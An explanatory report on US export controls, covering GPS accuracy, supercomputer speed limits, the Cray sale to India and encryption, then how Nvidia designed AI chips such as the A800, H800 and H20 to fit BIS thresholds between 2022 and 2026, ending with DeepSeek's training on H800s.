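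In 1991, a panel report in the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete. According to Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, 1998), *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, concluded that trying to control machines below 7,000 MTOPS would be too expensive and increasingly futile. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reported that by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so an ordinary office computer could exceed the 1996 limit.

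Officials came to set the performance limit for computer exports according to the market. In August 2000 they expected a 26,000 MTOPS machine to be widely available within months, and they set the limit at 28,000. Two years later, Defense Department officials told GAO that they had chosen a limit of 190,000 based on the market and what they thought they could control, without considering the military uses of such computers.

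### Why GAO called the system ineffective

*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) argued that export controls on powerful computers make sense only if three conditions hold. Some important military work must be impossible, or possible only in a much poorer form, without these computers. Some hostile country must be able to do that work if it gets them. And the computers must have features that let governments control them.

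GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the last condition had failed, because buyers could cluster computers that needed no licence. Researchers had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit, from parts on general sale. By simple addition, twenty of the fastest mass-market processors of that summer would have been enough. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". One of the clusters pictured in the report was at a research centre in India.

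MTOPS was also a poor unit of measurement. It depended mainly on a processor's clock speed and left out how quickly a machine fetched data from memory and how its parts exchanged results. A similar omission later let the H20 keep its fast memory. Government, industry and academic experts had found in 1997 that real performance could differ from the rated figure by a factor of two.

GAO's evidence on clusters was more mixed than its conclusion. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that a cluster was much easier to build than to run. Someone who built their own had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data between machines by hand, whereas a manufacturer supplied software for this. A buyer with enough patience and skilled staff could therefore get around the limit by clustering, but nobody measured how much of either it took.

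Congress had required the president to list every significant military use of computers below any new limit. The 1998 Stanford study identified 172 such uses up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them above the previous limit of 20,000. The president's report of August 2000 covered 22. It relied on the Stanford researchers and said that most third-tier countries could not make good use of powerful computers, but the researchers had written that they could not tell whether this was so. They had asked the national security agencies what each country could do and "received few answers".

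### Why GAO also objected to raising the limit

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found the increase in the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS poorly justified, although GAO's 2000 report might have led readers to expect it to welcome a higher limit.

The administration had said that new servers with 32 Intel processors would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was producing one in May 2002. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to, because there was little software or demand for such powerful servers. The Commerce Department had relied on information from industry, and its officials said they had no resources for a formal study of foreign availability.

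The lost sales were small too. In 2001, American firms applied for 16 licences to export computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and the government refused one. Japan, the other main exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year. The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement kept their limit at 28,000 MTOPS, so American sellers now had more freedom than their competitors, nearly the opposite of the usual complaint that controls hand business to foreigners.

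GAO also objected that the higher limit would let countries buy computers they had found difficult to build themselves. The State Department replied that clustering had made control impossible, much as GAO had said two years earlier. But a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster could not match a single powerful machine.

The two GAO reports are easier to reconcile if the limit hindered users without stopping them. A cluster with slow links runs calculations that split into independent pieces efficiently but wastes much of its time on others. The limit failed if its purpose was to keep Chinese weapons designers away from fast computers altogether, but it may have succeeded for a while if the purpose was to make their work slower and more tedious. GAO judged it by the first purpose and had no data on the second.

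In 1997 it emerged that Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and Chinese research centres with possible military links had obtained American-made computers that they didn't need to cluster. Congress tightened the rules in response. American officials were supposed to visit buyers to check how they used the machines, but by January 2002 more than 700 visits in China were still outstanding. The Chinese government decided when those visits could take place.

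In 2004, a panel of government and industry experts agreed on a simpler measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, which replaced the widely disliked MTOPS. GAO had already pointed out that the alternatives to MTOPS then under study would not solve the problem of clustering.

### India's Cray

India received a supercomputer, which critics of the computer controls often left out when they said that the United States refused India one and India built its own.

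India wanted at least two U.S. supercomputers to forecast the monsoon, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. U.S. officials worried that India would use them to design nuclear weapons, or that the Soviet Union would learn from them. After a year of deadlock, negotiators reached a tentative deal in December 1986, and the two governments signed it in October 1987. The Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987) records the minister K. Natwar Singh's explanation of the terms to the Indian parliament that November. The United States would release the Cray XMP-14 but not the larger XMP-24. Singh said that the two models had identical processors and that the smaller one met India's needs.

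The XMP-14 was a small model that Cray sold to anybody, not a deliberately weakened one. But Washington had chosen that size for India. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi wrote to President Reagan that October that he hoped it would be "upgraded quickly", in a letter published by the National Security Archive (1987).

The machine went to the weather service in 1988 with American guards, and the conditions seem to have held. The Washington Post report *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) cites an Indian newspaper story that the guards turned away engineers who wanted to run calculations for a fighter aircraft and for missiles. The American security lasted until 1994, according to *Fray over Cray*, an article by Martin and Raghuram in the Indian magazine Down To Earth.

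Cray built machine number 1205, priced at $10 million, for the second sale, to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. India withdrew in December 1992, after American officials had argued about safeguards for two years. By then no other customer wanted the machine, whose technology was 11 years old. Auerbach reported in March 1993 that Cray was using it to test spare parts at its Wisconsin factory.

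#### Where PARAM came from

After the United States denied India a supercomputer, the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988, according to C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India*. C-DAC had its first supercomputer, PARAM, ready in July 1991. PARAM linked up to 256 small, readily available computers, making it the kind of cluster that later worried GAO.

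The collapse of the second Cray sale cannot have caused India to build the PARAM, because C-DAC began work in the year the first Cray arrived and delivered the first PARAM 17 months before the second sale collapsed. *Regimes of Denial and our Required Responses to Them* (Siddhartha, 1996), a talk to Indian industrialists, dates India's first parallel computer project to 1986, at an aerospace laboratory in Bangalore. The likeliest spur for the PARAM was the whole experience of slow negotiations, guards and the refusal of the XMP-24, on top of research that had already started.

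Accounts of PARAM's success also vary. Auerbach reported that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy. But in 1996 Martin and Raghuram put the newest PARAM at 2 billion operations a second. Together, those figures would mean the Cray managed about 70 million, below every American definition of a supercomputer since 1988. Auerbach's comparison probably made generous use of theoretical peak speeds. American energy officials later estimated PARAM at about 2,000 MTOPS, though India would not let them test it.

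Auerbach also mentioned at least five foreign buyers, in Canada, Britain, Germany and Russia. According to the 1996 article, 30 machines had been sold since 1991, four of them abroad. At $350,000 each, those four would have brought in much less than the price of one Cray.

#### A lost market or a slower rival

Lisa Kjaer, who ran Cray's trade affairs in Washington, said that the American government had "essentially created competition" for its own computer makers. But Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, thought the policy was vindicated because India had to build its own computer, which was much weaker.

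Kjaer's prediction that India would stop buying from Cray looked wrong within four years. The United States relaxed its controls on computer exports to India in October 1995. By the next autumn, India's main nuclear research centre was planning to buy a Cray, although it had built its own parallel computers. The head of its computer division said those machines would need modification for some high-speed jobs. The weather service reportedly wanted a new Cray too. C-DAC was losing engineers to Silicon Graphics, the American company that had joined up with Cray Research.

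People who had worked on both machines disagreed about PARAM's quality. Lokesh Bhasin, who had helped to move a weather forecasting program from the Cray to PARAM and by then worked for Silicon Graphics, said that the results were inexact and the performance unstable. Vijay Bhatkar, the head of C-DAC, replied that the program was written for a Cray and that PARAM had still met the target. Either way, India saved money on hardware but used more of its programmers' time.

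Other evidence also counts against the claim of a lost market. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that American exporters reported no sales lost to foreign sellers in third-tier countries, and that India's machines were still well behind. Firms that wanted looser rules had good reason to report any losses. The March 1995 Cray bankruptcy in Siddhartha's timeline was that of Cray Computer Corporation, a separate company that Seymour Cray founded after leaving the one that dealt with India.

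It is harder to tell whether the policy slowed India's weapons. A Department of Energy study in June 1998 found that faster computers helped a nuclear programme mainly when it had data from real explosions. India had tested only once, in 1974, before it conducted several more tests in May 1998. According to the study, India could then make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. On this evidence, an unrestricted Cray in 1990 would have helped India's bomb designers only modestly. The refusal may have mattered more for missiles and aircraft, but the Defense Department and other agencies told GAO they had no information about such uses.

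In April 1995 India responded to the affair by adding parallel supercomputers to its list of goods that need an export licence.

### Counting foreign encryption

Software is easier to copy than a computer, so the reviewers of encryption policy focused on what foreigners could already get elsewhere. A different committee of the National Research Council published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* in 1996. Foreign buyers could find strong standalone encryption programs, but American firms still dominated the general-purpose software that most people would want encryption built into. The committee therefore recommended loosening the controls step by step and letting firms easily export 56-bit encryption, when the usual limit was 40 bits.

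The committee also found that the export rules reduced the supply of strong encryption inside the United States. Software companies disliked making separate domestic and foreign versions, and some sold the weaker one to everyone. Degrading an export can therefore weaken the domestic product too, even without an attacker or a forgotten setting.

Three years later, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, tried to count the encryption products made outside the United States. Hoffman worked at George Washington University and Balenson at Network Associates, an American security company with an interest in exporting. They found 805 products from 35 countries, 149 more than in a survey of December 1997. Of the 805, at least 167 used strong encryption. They judged the foreign products to be about as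 good as American ones on average.

The survey shows convincingly that a determined foreign buyer could get strong encryption. It does not show how many did, because a product on sale may have few customers, and most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser. The NSA could have gone on reading careless users' messages even with 167 strong foreign products on the market. The harm to American firms and their customers, which grew with every purchase made over the internet, was a stronger reason to relax the rules.

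### Secret evidence and the pressure to relax

These reviewers all measured how easily a buyer could get equivalent performance by correcting the GPS signal, clustering weaker computers or buying from another supplier. None of them published an example of a missile that missed because the GPS signal was degraded, or of a message that the NSA read because its sender had a 40-bit key.

| Restriction | What reviewers measured | Secret evidence |
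|---|---|---|
| Blurred GPS | Accuracy with and without corrections | Intelligence agencies briefed the committee on threats |
| Computer speed limits | Power of clusters, machines on sale, military uses | Agencies had gathered little about foreign users |
| Short encryption keys | Foreign products, costs to American firms | Most of the 1996 committee heard secret briefings, but the 1999 survey had only public sources |

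Thirteen of the sixteen members of the 1996 encryption committee had security clearances, and they concluded that people could sensibly debate the policy without classified information. This is somewhat reassuring because they had seen material the other three had not, but readers still have to trust their judgement. In GAO's review of computers, investigators could ask for the relevant intelligence, but nobody had collected it systematically.

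Reviews of this kind are likely to favour relaxing a restriction even when it has worked, because foreign products and workarounds appear in public and multiply over the years, while the benefits stay secret or go unrecorded. The GPS decision is least affected by this bias because the Secretary of Defense recommended it, in coordination with the Director of Central Intelligence among others. These officials would have known of any successes and had the most reason to defend them.

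The military could also accept an undegraded civilian GPS signal because it could jam that signal over a battlefield without affecting the rest of the world. Officials had no such alternative to the computer limits, so they never abolished them and instead kept raising them above the performance of computers already on the market. Business on the internet needed strong encryption keys at both ends of a connection. By 2000 the government's limit on encryption exports inconvenienced American companies, and foreign customers could avoid it by downloading a program from another country.

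Reviewers' advice seldom changed policy quickly. The blurring of GPS lasted five years after the National Research Council recommended ending it immediately. In 1998, GAO asked the Defense Department to assess what countries of concern were doing with powerful computers, but it still had not received the assessment in 2002. GAO's 2000 report also recommended that the Secretary of Defense determine what countermeasures the United States needed against foreign military computing. GAO lists the outcome of that recommendation as "No action taken."

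## AI chips built to fit US export thresholds, 2022 to 2026

For more than a decade, American officials kept raising the limit on computer exports so that it stayed above the machines already on sale. With AI chips, they began by tightening controls. BIS set a limit in October 2022, Nvidia designed two chips to fit below it, and BIS changed the limit a year later to cover them. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit below the new limit, and in April 2025 the government required licences for that chip too. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy and offered to consider licences for the H200, an older chip that had not been slowed for export and was more than six times as fast as the H20.

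Outsiders can check this history more easily than the GPS or encryption cases because BIS publishes exact figures for most of its limits, Nvidia publishes data sheets, and comparing the two takes only simple arithmetic.

### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

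TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times a second the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third at its maximum speed. Data sheets conventionally count each of these steps as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, the score is the trillions of operations a second on the data sheet multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip's score differs between number formats, the highest one counts.

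Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100 on 16-bit numbers, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half the work because many of the numbers are zero. The export rule doesn't count this speedup, so the H100's total processing performance (TPP) is half of 1,979 multiplied by 16, or about 15,800. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations a second without the speedup, so its TPP is 2,368, or 15 per cent of the H100's.

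Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's processor silicon that uses modern, three-dimensional transistors. The H100 has 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4. The H20 has the same area, but most of its arithmetic units are switched off, so its density is 2.9.

These are the figures for the six chips that matter most, in the versions Nvidia makes for its own server boards:

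| Chip | Kind | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Full version, 2020 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s |
| A800 | Capped | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H100 | Full version, 2022 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H800 | Capped | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H20 | Capped | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
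| H200 | Older chip, uncut | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |

The interconnect column gives the speed of NVLink, which connects Nvidia's chips to each other. CSIS lists 300 GB/s for the H800, but Nvidia's data sheet and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer that trained models on the chip, both give 400 GB/s.

The A800 and H800 match the full versions in every column except interconnect. For the H20, Nvidia instead cut arithmetic performance by 85 per cent, left the interconnect unchanged and fitted faster memory than the H100 has.

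### October 2022: slower links

The controls began in August 2022, when the government told Nvidia in a private letter that it would need licences to sell the A100 and H100 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October, and its limits on chips took effect two weeks later. BIS presumed that it would deny most licence applications.

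A chip needed a licence only if its processing score was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips, excluding memory, carried a total of at least 600 GB/s. BIS calculated the score in nearly the same way as the measure it later named TPP. The A100 scores 4,992 and its NVLink runs at exactly 600 GB/s, so BIS had evidently set both thresholds to cover that chip.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a maker could avoid it by lowering either figure. Nvidia lowered the interconnect speed and was offering the A800 to Chinese customers by November, a month after the rule. The H800 followed in March 2023. The rule also counted the link to the host computer, which adds 64 GB/s on the A800 and 128 GB/s on the H800, so their totals came to 464 and 528 GB/s.

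The H800 therefore went on sale in China with a processing score more than three times the rule's threshold. Because its NVLink was slower, each exchange of data between chips took 2.25 times as long as on an H100. A training run that spends a tenth of its time on exchanges would take 12.5 per cent longer, compared with 5 per cent for the A800. Nvidia also removed nearly all of the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which physicists need for simulations but AI developers hardly use. It may have done so to avoid the older supercomputer rules, which count only 64-bit operations.

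BIS included interconnect because it was worried about supercomputers as well as AI, and a supercomputer's performance depends heavily on the links between its processors. But CSIS thinks the agency overrated interconnect as a chokepoint. It also says the limit was easy to evade, since makers could understate a link's speed or sell chips whose link speed the buyer could change later. BIS took the figures from the makers' own manuals and brochures. CSIS gives no example of a maker evading the limit in this way, and Nvidia had no need to, because its chips' actual link speeds were already under the limit.

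### October 2023: fewer operations

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the 2022 test on 17 October 2023. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, it announced that it was dropping interconnect as a criterion and adding performance density, to "preempt future workarounds". In the rule, BIS explained that it wanted to control some chips that fell under the 2022 limits but were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

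The density test addresses sellers who divide one big chip into several small ones to get under the TPP limit. Suppose a chip has a TPP of 8,000 on 800 square millimetres. Each half would have a TPP of 4,000, under the old limit of 4,800, yet a buyer who took both would lose only some speed in the connection between them. The density, which is TPP divided by area, is 10 for the whole chip and for each half, so a density limit that covers the whole chip also covers the halves.

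For data-centre chips going to China, the new rule set up two tiers:

| The chip's figures | What the seller must do |
|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more | Apply for a licence, which BIS presumes it will deny |
| TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify BIS, which decides within 25 days whether the sale needs a licence |

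The 4,800 processing limit stayed, and the 1,600 limit applies only to dense chips, so CSIS is only half right to describe this as a cut from 4,800 to 1,600. The density limit of 5.92 is just below the A100's 6.0, so the A100 still marked the boundary. BIS explained the lower tier by saying that a buyer with enough resources could use these weaker chips to train large AI systems, and so conceded that clustering works for buyers who can pay for it.

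Companies had asked for more notice and simpler rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile, and it allowed about 30 days before the 2023 rule took effect. But on 23 October 2023 the government told Nvidia that the limits on its most powerful data-centre chips applied immediately, which ended sales of the A800 and H800. One commenter had complained that only a small group of specialists could follow the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed. In April 2024, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) added another thirty pages of updates and corrections.

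#### The H20

The press reported on the H20 in November 2023, within weeks of the rule, and Nvidia sold it widely in China during 2024. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 at which the lower tier begins. Chips with a lower TPP can still be covered if their performance density is at least 3.2, but the H20's is 2.9. Nvidia therefore needed neither a licence nor a notification to sell it in China.

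Because BIS no longer measured interconnect, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full 900 GB/s. Neither version of the rule had measured memory bandwidth. How much this omission mattered depends on the workload. When the 70-billion-weight model discussed earlier serves a single user, the chip reads all the weights and does about 140 billion operations for each token.

| | Reading the weights | Doing the arithmetic | Fragments a second |
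|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 20.9 milliseconds | 0.07 milliseconds | 48 |
| H20 | 17.5 milliseconds | 0.47 milliseconds | 57 |

The last column assumes the chip does both jobs at the same time, so only the slower one counts. The H20 beats the H100 on this workload because both chips spend nearly all their time waiting for memory, and the arithmetic units the H20 lacks would have sat idle.

The H20's advantage disappears as more people use the model at once, because they can share each pass through the weights but need separate arithmetic. On these figures, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at nearly 300. Training relies much more heavily on arithmetic, and a buyer would need between six and seven H20s to match the arithmetic capacity of one H100. Real chips do not reach their theoretical peaks, so these numbers show the direction of the difference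 better than its size.

BIS had also exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,300. In December 2023 the company released a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with 14,592 processor cores instead of 16,384 and a TPP of about 4,700.

That same month, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chipmakers about redesigning products around a particular limit. CSIS quotes her as saying that if the result enabled AI work in China, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The H20 was already known by then, and the government took 16 months to control it.

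In December 2024 the US government restricted sales to China of stacked memory, which CSIS notes only a handful of companies can make. The restriction covered memory that Chinese firms might buy to build their own AI chips, but not memory that Nvidia had already packaged into an H20. For another four months, Chinese customers could therefore legally buy stacked memory as part of a finished chip.

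### April 2025: a limit by letter

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the H20, or any other chip with the same memory or interconnect bandwidth. The government said it was imposing the requirement because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for chips it could no longer sell.

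This closed the gap that had made the H20 attractive, but the government did it in a private letter instead of a published rule, so public information about the new limit comes from Nvidia's disclosures and the press. That August, reports put the memory bandwidth limit at 1,400 GB/s when describing the RTX 6000D, the next chip Nvidia had designed to fit. It used ordinary graphics memory instead of stacked memory and reached 1,398 GB/s.

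By then the government had reversed its ban on the H20. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) dates the reversal to about three months after the ban, when officials assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed sales of capped chips to China. Lawyers immediately questioned the agreement because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation to implement the agreement.

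The Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly because they suspected it contained a backdoor, which Nvidia denied. In September they reportedly told the largest Chinese internet companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX 6000D as well. Nvidia had designed that chip to come within two gigabytes a second of the US bandwidth limit, but meeting the limit was not much use if the Chinese government would not allow the purchase.

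### How close the products came

Putting the limits next to the products gives a fairly consistent picture:

| Limit | Product | Its figure | Distance below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: total links of 600 GB/s | A800 | 464 GB/s | 23% |
| October 2022: total links of 600 GB/s | H800 | 528 GB/s | 12% |
| October 2023: TPP of 2,400 | H20 | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| October 2023: density of 3.2 | H20 | 2.9 | 9% |
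| October 2023: TPP of 4,800 for chips outside data centres | RTX 4090 D | about 4,700 | 2% |
| April 2025: memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s | RTX 6000D | 1,398 GB/s | 0.1% |

Every limit led to at least one product made to fit it, usually within a few months. Nvidia openly described these chips as versions that complied with the export rules, and designing them was legal.

It is much harder to tell from rules and data sheets whether the cuts mattered. The H20 sold well, but its buyers could not legally buy an H100, so their alternatives were smuggled or Chinese chips. Their orders show only that the H20 was worth its price to people with no better legal option.

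The government's decisions are some evidence that the cuts were too small. After a year it decided that the A800 and H800 were still too useful to sell freely, and after more than a year it decided the same about the H20. These judgments seem informative because officials had access to intelligence and had set the limits themselves. But BIS published no measurements of capped chips in use, and by 2025 decisions to restrict or release a chip were also part of a trade dispute with China. The H20 went from forbidden to permitted in about three months without any change to the chip.

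If the two designs failed, they also failed in different ways. The H800's cap limited training only slightly, because buyers kept the full arithmetic speed and could write software that communicated less. The H20's cap limited training severely but barely affected some kinds of inference. Whether capped chips worked therefore depends on the chip and the job.

### January 2026: the H200

According to the legal news site JD Supra, President Trump decided on 8 December 2025 to allow sales of the H200 in return for a 25 per cent fee, and the decision also covered AMD's comparable MI325X. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect on 15 January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

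The rule changed how BIS reviews licence applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. BIS now judges each application on its merits instead of starting from a presumption of denial. The rule did not raise the 2023 thresholds, so the H200, with a TPP of 15,832, is far above them and still needs a licence.

BIS set those ceilings just above the AMD chip, the stronger of two chips already on sale, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The other was the H200, which Nvidia had not designed to fit the ceilings. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, far exceeds both ceilings. BIS also required that a chip already be on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, which rules out new chips designed for China.

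The exporter has to meet a long list of other conditions:

- American customers must not wait longer for any advanced chip because of the Chinese order, and the order must not take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.
- China's total share of a given chip may not exceed half of what American customers have received, measured in TPP. If they have received a million H200s, China may have up to 500,000.
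- The buyer and anyone who uses the chips remotely must not be military users, weapons programmes or blacklisted companies.
- The buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers. The exporter gives BIS a list of remote users from eight places, among them China, Russia and Iran, and describes the physical security of the site.
- A company that rents out the chips may not pass on model weights trained on them to users it hasn't disclosed, unless BIS agrees.
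- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment in the United States, to confirm that the chips perform as the exporter described.

The laboratory test is a real change from 2022, when BIS relied on the chipmaker's published specifications. Most of the conditions concern who uses the chips and how many they get rather than performance, much as the American guards on India's Cray controlled who could run what on it. BIS can check a chip's speed before export, but it relies largely on the exporter and buyer to certify how a data centre in China uses the chips.

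The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States itself, and TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States before they go to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government imposed a new tariff on chips at the same time, using the same performance thresholds. Reuters gives the rate as 25 per cent on chips that pass through on their way to China. The government uses this tariff to collect the fee Trump announced, probably because the constitution bans taxes on exports but not on imports.

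Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the agency's announcement that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Critics question how strictly the agency applied those conditions. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Nvidia says the process took more than half a year and came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

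Figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November partly support both accounts. The Associated Press reports in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (ABC News, 2026) that by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, across 21 applications. This was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips the two firms had asked for. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, all of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. The January rule excludes military users, but the Pentagon's list is separate, and a company on it can still get a licence.

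### Beijing's limits

Although the US had approved H200 exports to China, few of the chips were shipped through most of 2026. On the day the rule became public, Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026) cited a remark by David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, that China was "rejecting" the H200. Six months later, Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

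By then, China had set up its own import licensing system. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that the first chips were arriving for the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. He puts each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. The chips needed approval from both Washington and Beijing, which were each deciding case by case.

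Reuters reported in November that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so under those rules the chips are already in China. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Sales of $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, and much less before it, would imply a few thousand dollars a chip, far below any likely price. Either most of the stock does not yet count as sold, or the estimate is too high.

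On 17 November, Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had none in its forecast. She did not say whether shipments would resume. A spokesperson said later that week that Nvidia had stopped despite holding approvals.

Beijing's limits are the most likely cause of the low H200 imports, though the scandal and the scrutiny in Washington may have contributed. If so, the H200 episode suggests that US export thresholds alone do not determine what China gets. The United States had offered a chip with the H100's full speed and better memory, but the Chinese government let in very few for most of the year.

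### November 2026: chips that never cross the border

Beijing's import limits do not affect chips that a Chinese company rents abroad, and American limits on sales to China did not stop such rentals either. The October 2023 BIS rule already required a licence to send restricted chips to data centres that Chinese-owned companies run abroad, so that these firms could not train models there. But a Chinese firm could still rent chips in a data centre run by another company. BIS asked the industry for comments on such rentals in the same document, and issued a general rule three years later.

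By then, Megaspeed had used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and had sold the computing power to big Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). The American government is investigating whether the company diverted restricted chips to China.

The interim rule of 16 November, which took effect immediately, requires companies to get a licence to ship advanced American chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. The rule also makes it harder for data centres anywhere to give Chinese companies remote access to AI chips, and for Chinese chip designers to have TSMC make their products. American technology companies may get exceptions.

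Unlike the controls that led to the A800 and the H20, this one regulates access to full-performance chips, so a seller can't respond by making a slower one. It also requires the government to know who is using the chips remotely from another country, which is much harder than checking a chip's specifications.

The Commerce Department apparently did not want the rule it issued. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called that unprecedented and inferred that Commerce had resisted to the end. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce stood in the way for months. Officials evidently disagreed about what the controls were for.

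Bessent said on 20 November that no further limits on sales of older chips to China were needed, because the proper restrictions were in place and "the remote access has been curtailed". He was praising a rule that his own department had issued four days earlier, and companies can comment on it until about mid-January 2027. Nvidia had said on 17 November that it was no longer making the sales he was defending.

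## What AI developers achieved with capped chips

Data sheets show what Nvidia removed from a capped chip, but only people who trained models on one can report how much the removal affected their work. DeepSeek, which used the H800, has published the fullest account. Most of the figures are the company's own, and it benefits from looking efficient, but outsiders can check some of the figures.

### DeepSeek-V3

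The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) describes a model with 671 billion weights, which DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words) using 2,048 H800s. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. On standard tests, the company found the model comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which OpenAI and Anthropic had released earlier that year.

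DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are believable. The company published the model's design, so anyone can calculate how much arithmetic it needs. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper from the same company, gives a figure of about 250 billion operations per token in training. To process 14.8 trillion tokens in the reported chip-hours, each chip would have had to average 386 trillion operations a second, or 39 per cent of an H800's peak on 16-bit numbers. A well-run cluster can manage that. This calculation can't confirm how many tokens DeepSeek used, or on which chips.

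*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares this with Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta that performed about as well or worse. Meta needed 30.84 million chip-hours on uncapped H100s, 11 times as many. Most of that difference comes from the design of the models. DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts", which uses only 37 billion of its weights for any one token, while Llama uses all of its weights. Zhao and colleagues count 2,448 billion operations per token for Llama, nearly ten times as many as for V3. V3's design would save that computation on any chip, so Meta could have used a similar design on its H100s.

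### What the slower links cost

A mixture-of-experts model puts a heavy load on the links between chips because its experts sit on different chips, and each token must be sent to the experts that process it. DeepSeek's engineers found that, without changes, their chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. They rearranged the work so that each chip did both at once, which eliminated nearly all of the time spent waiting for data.

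This took up 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, which the team set aside to move data. If uncapped chips had needed no units for this, the main training run would have taken about 46 days instead of 54.

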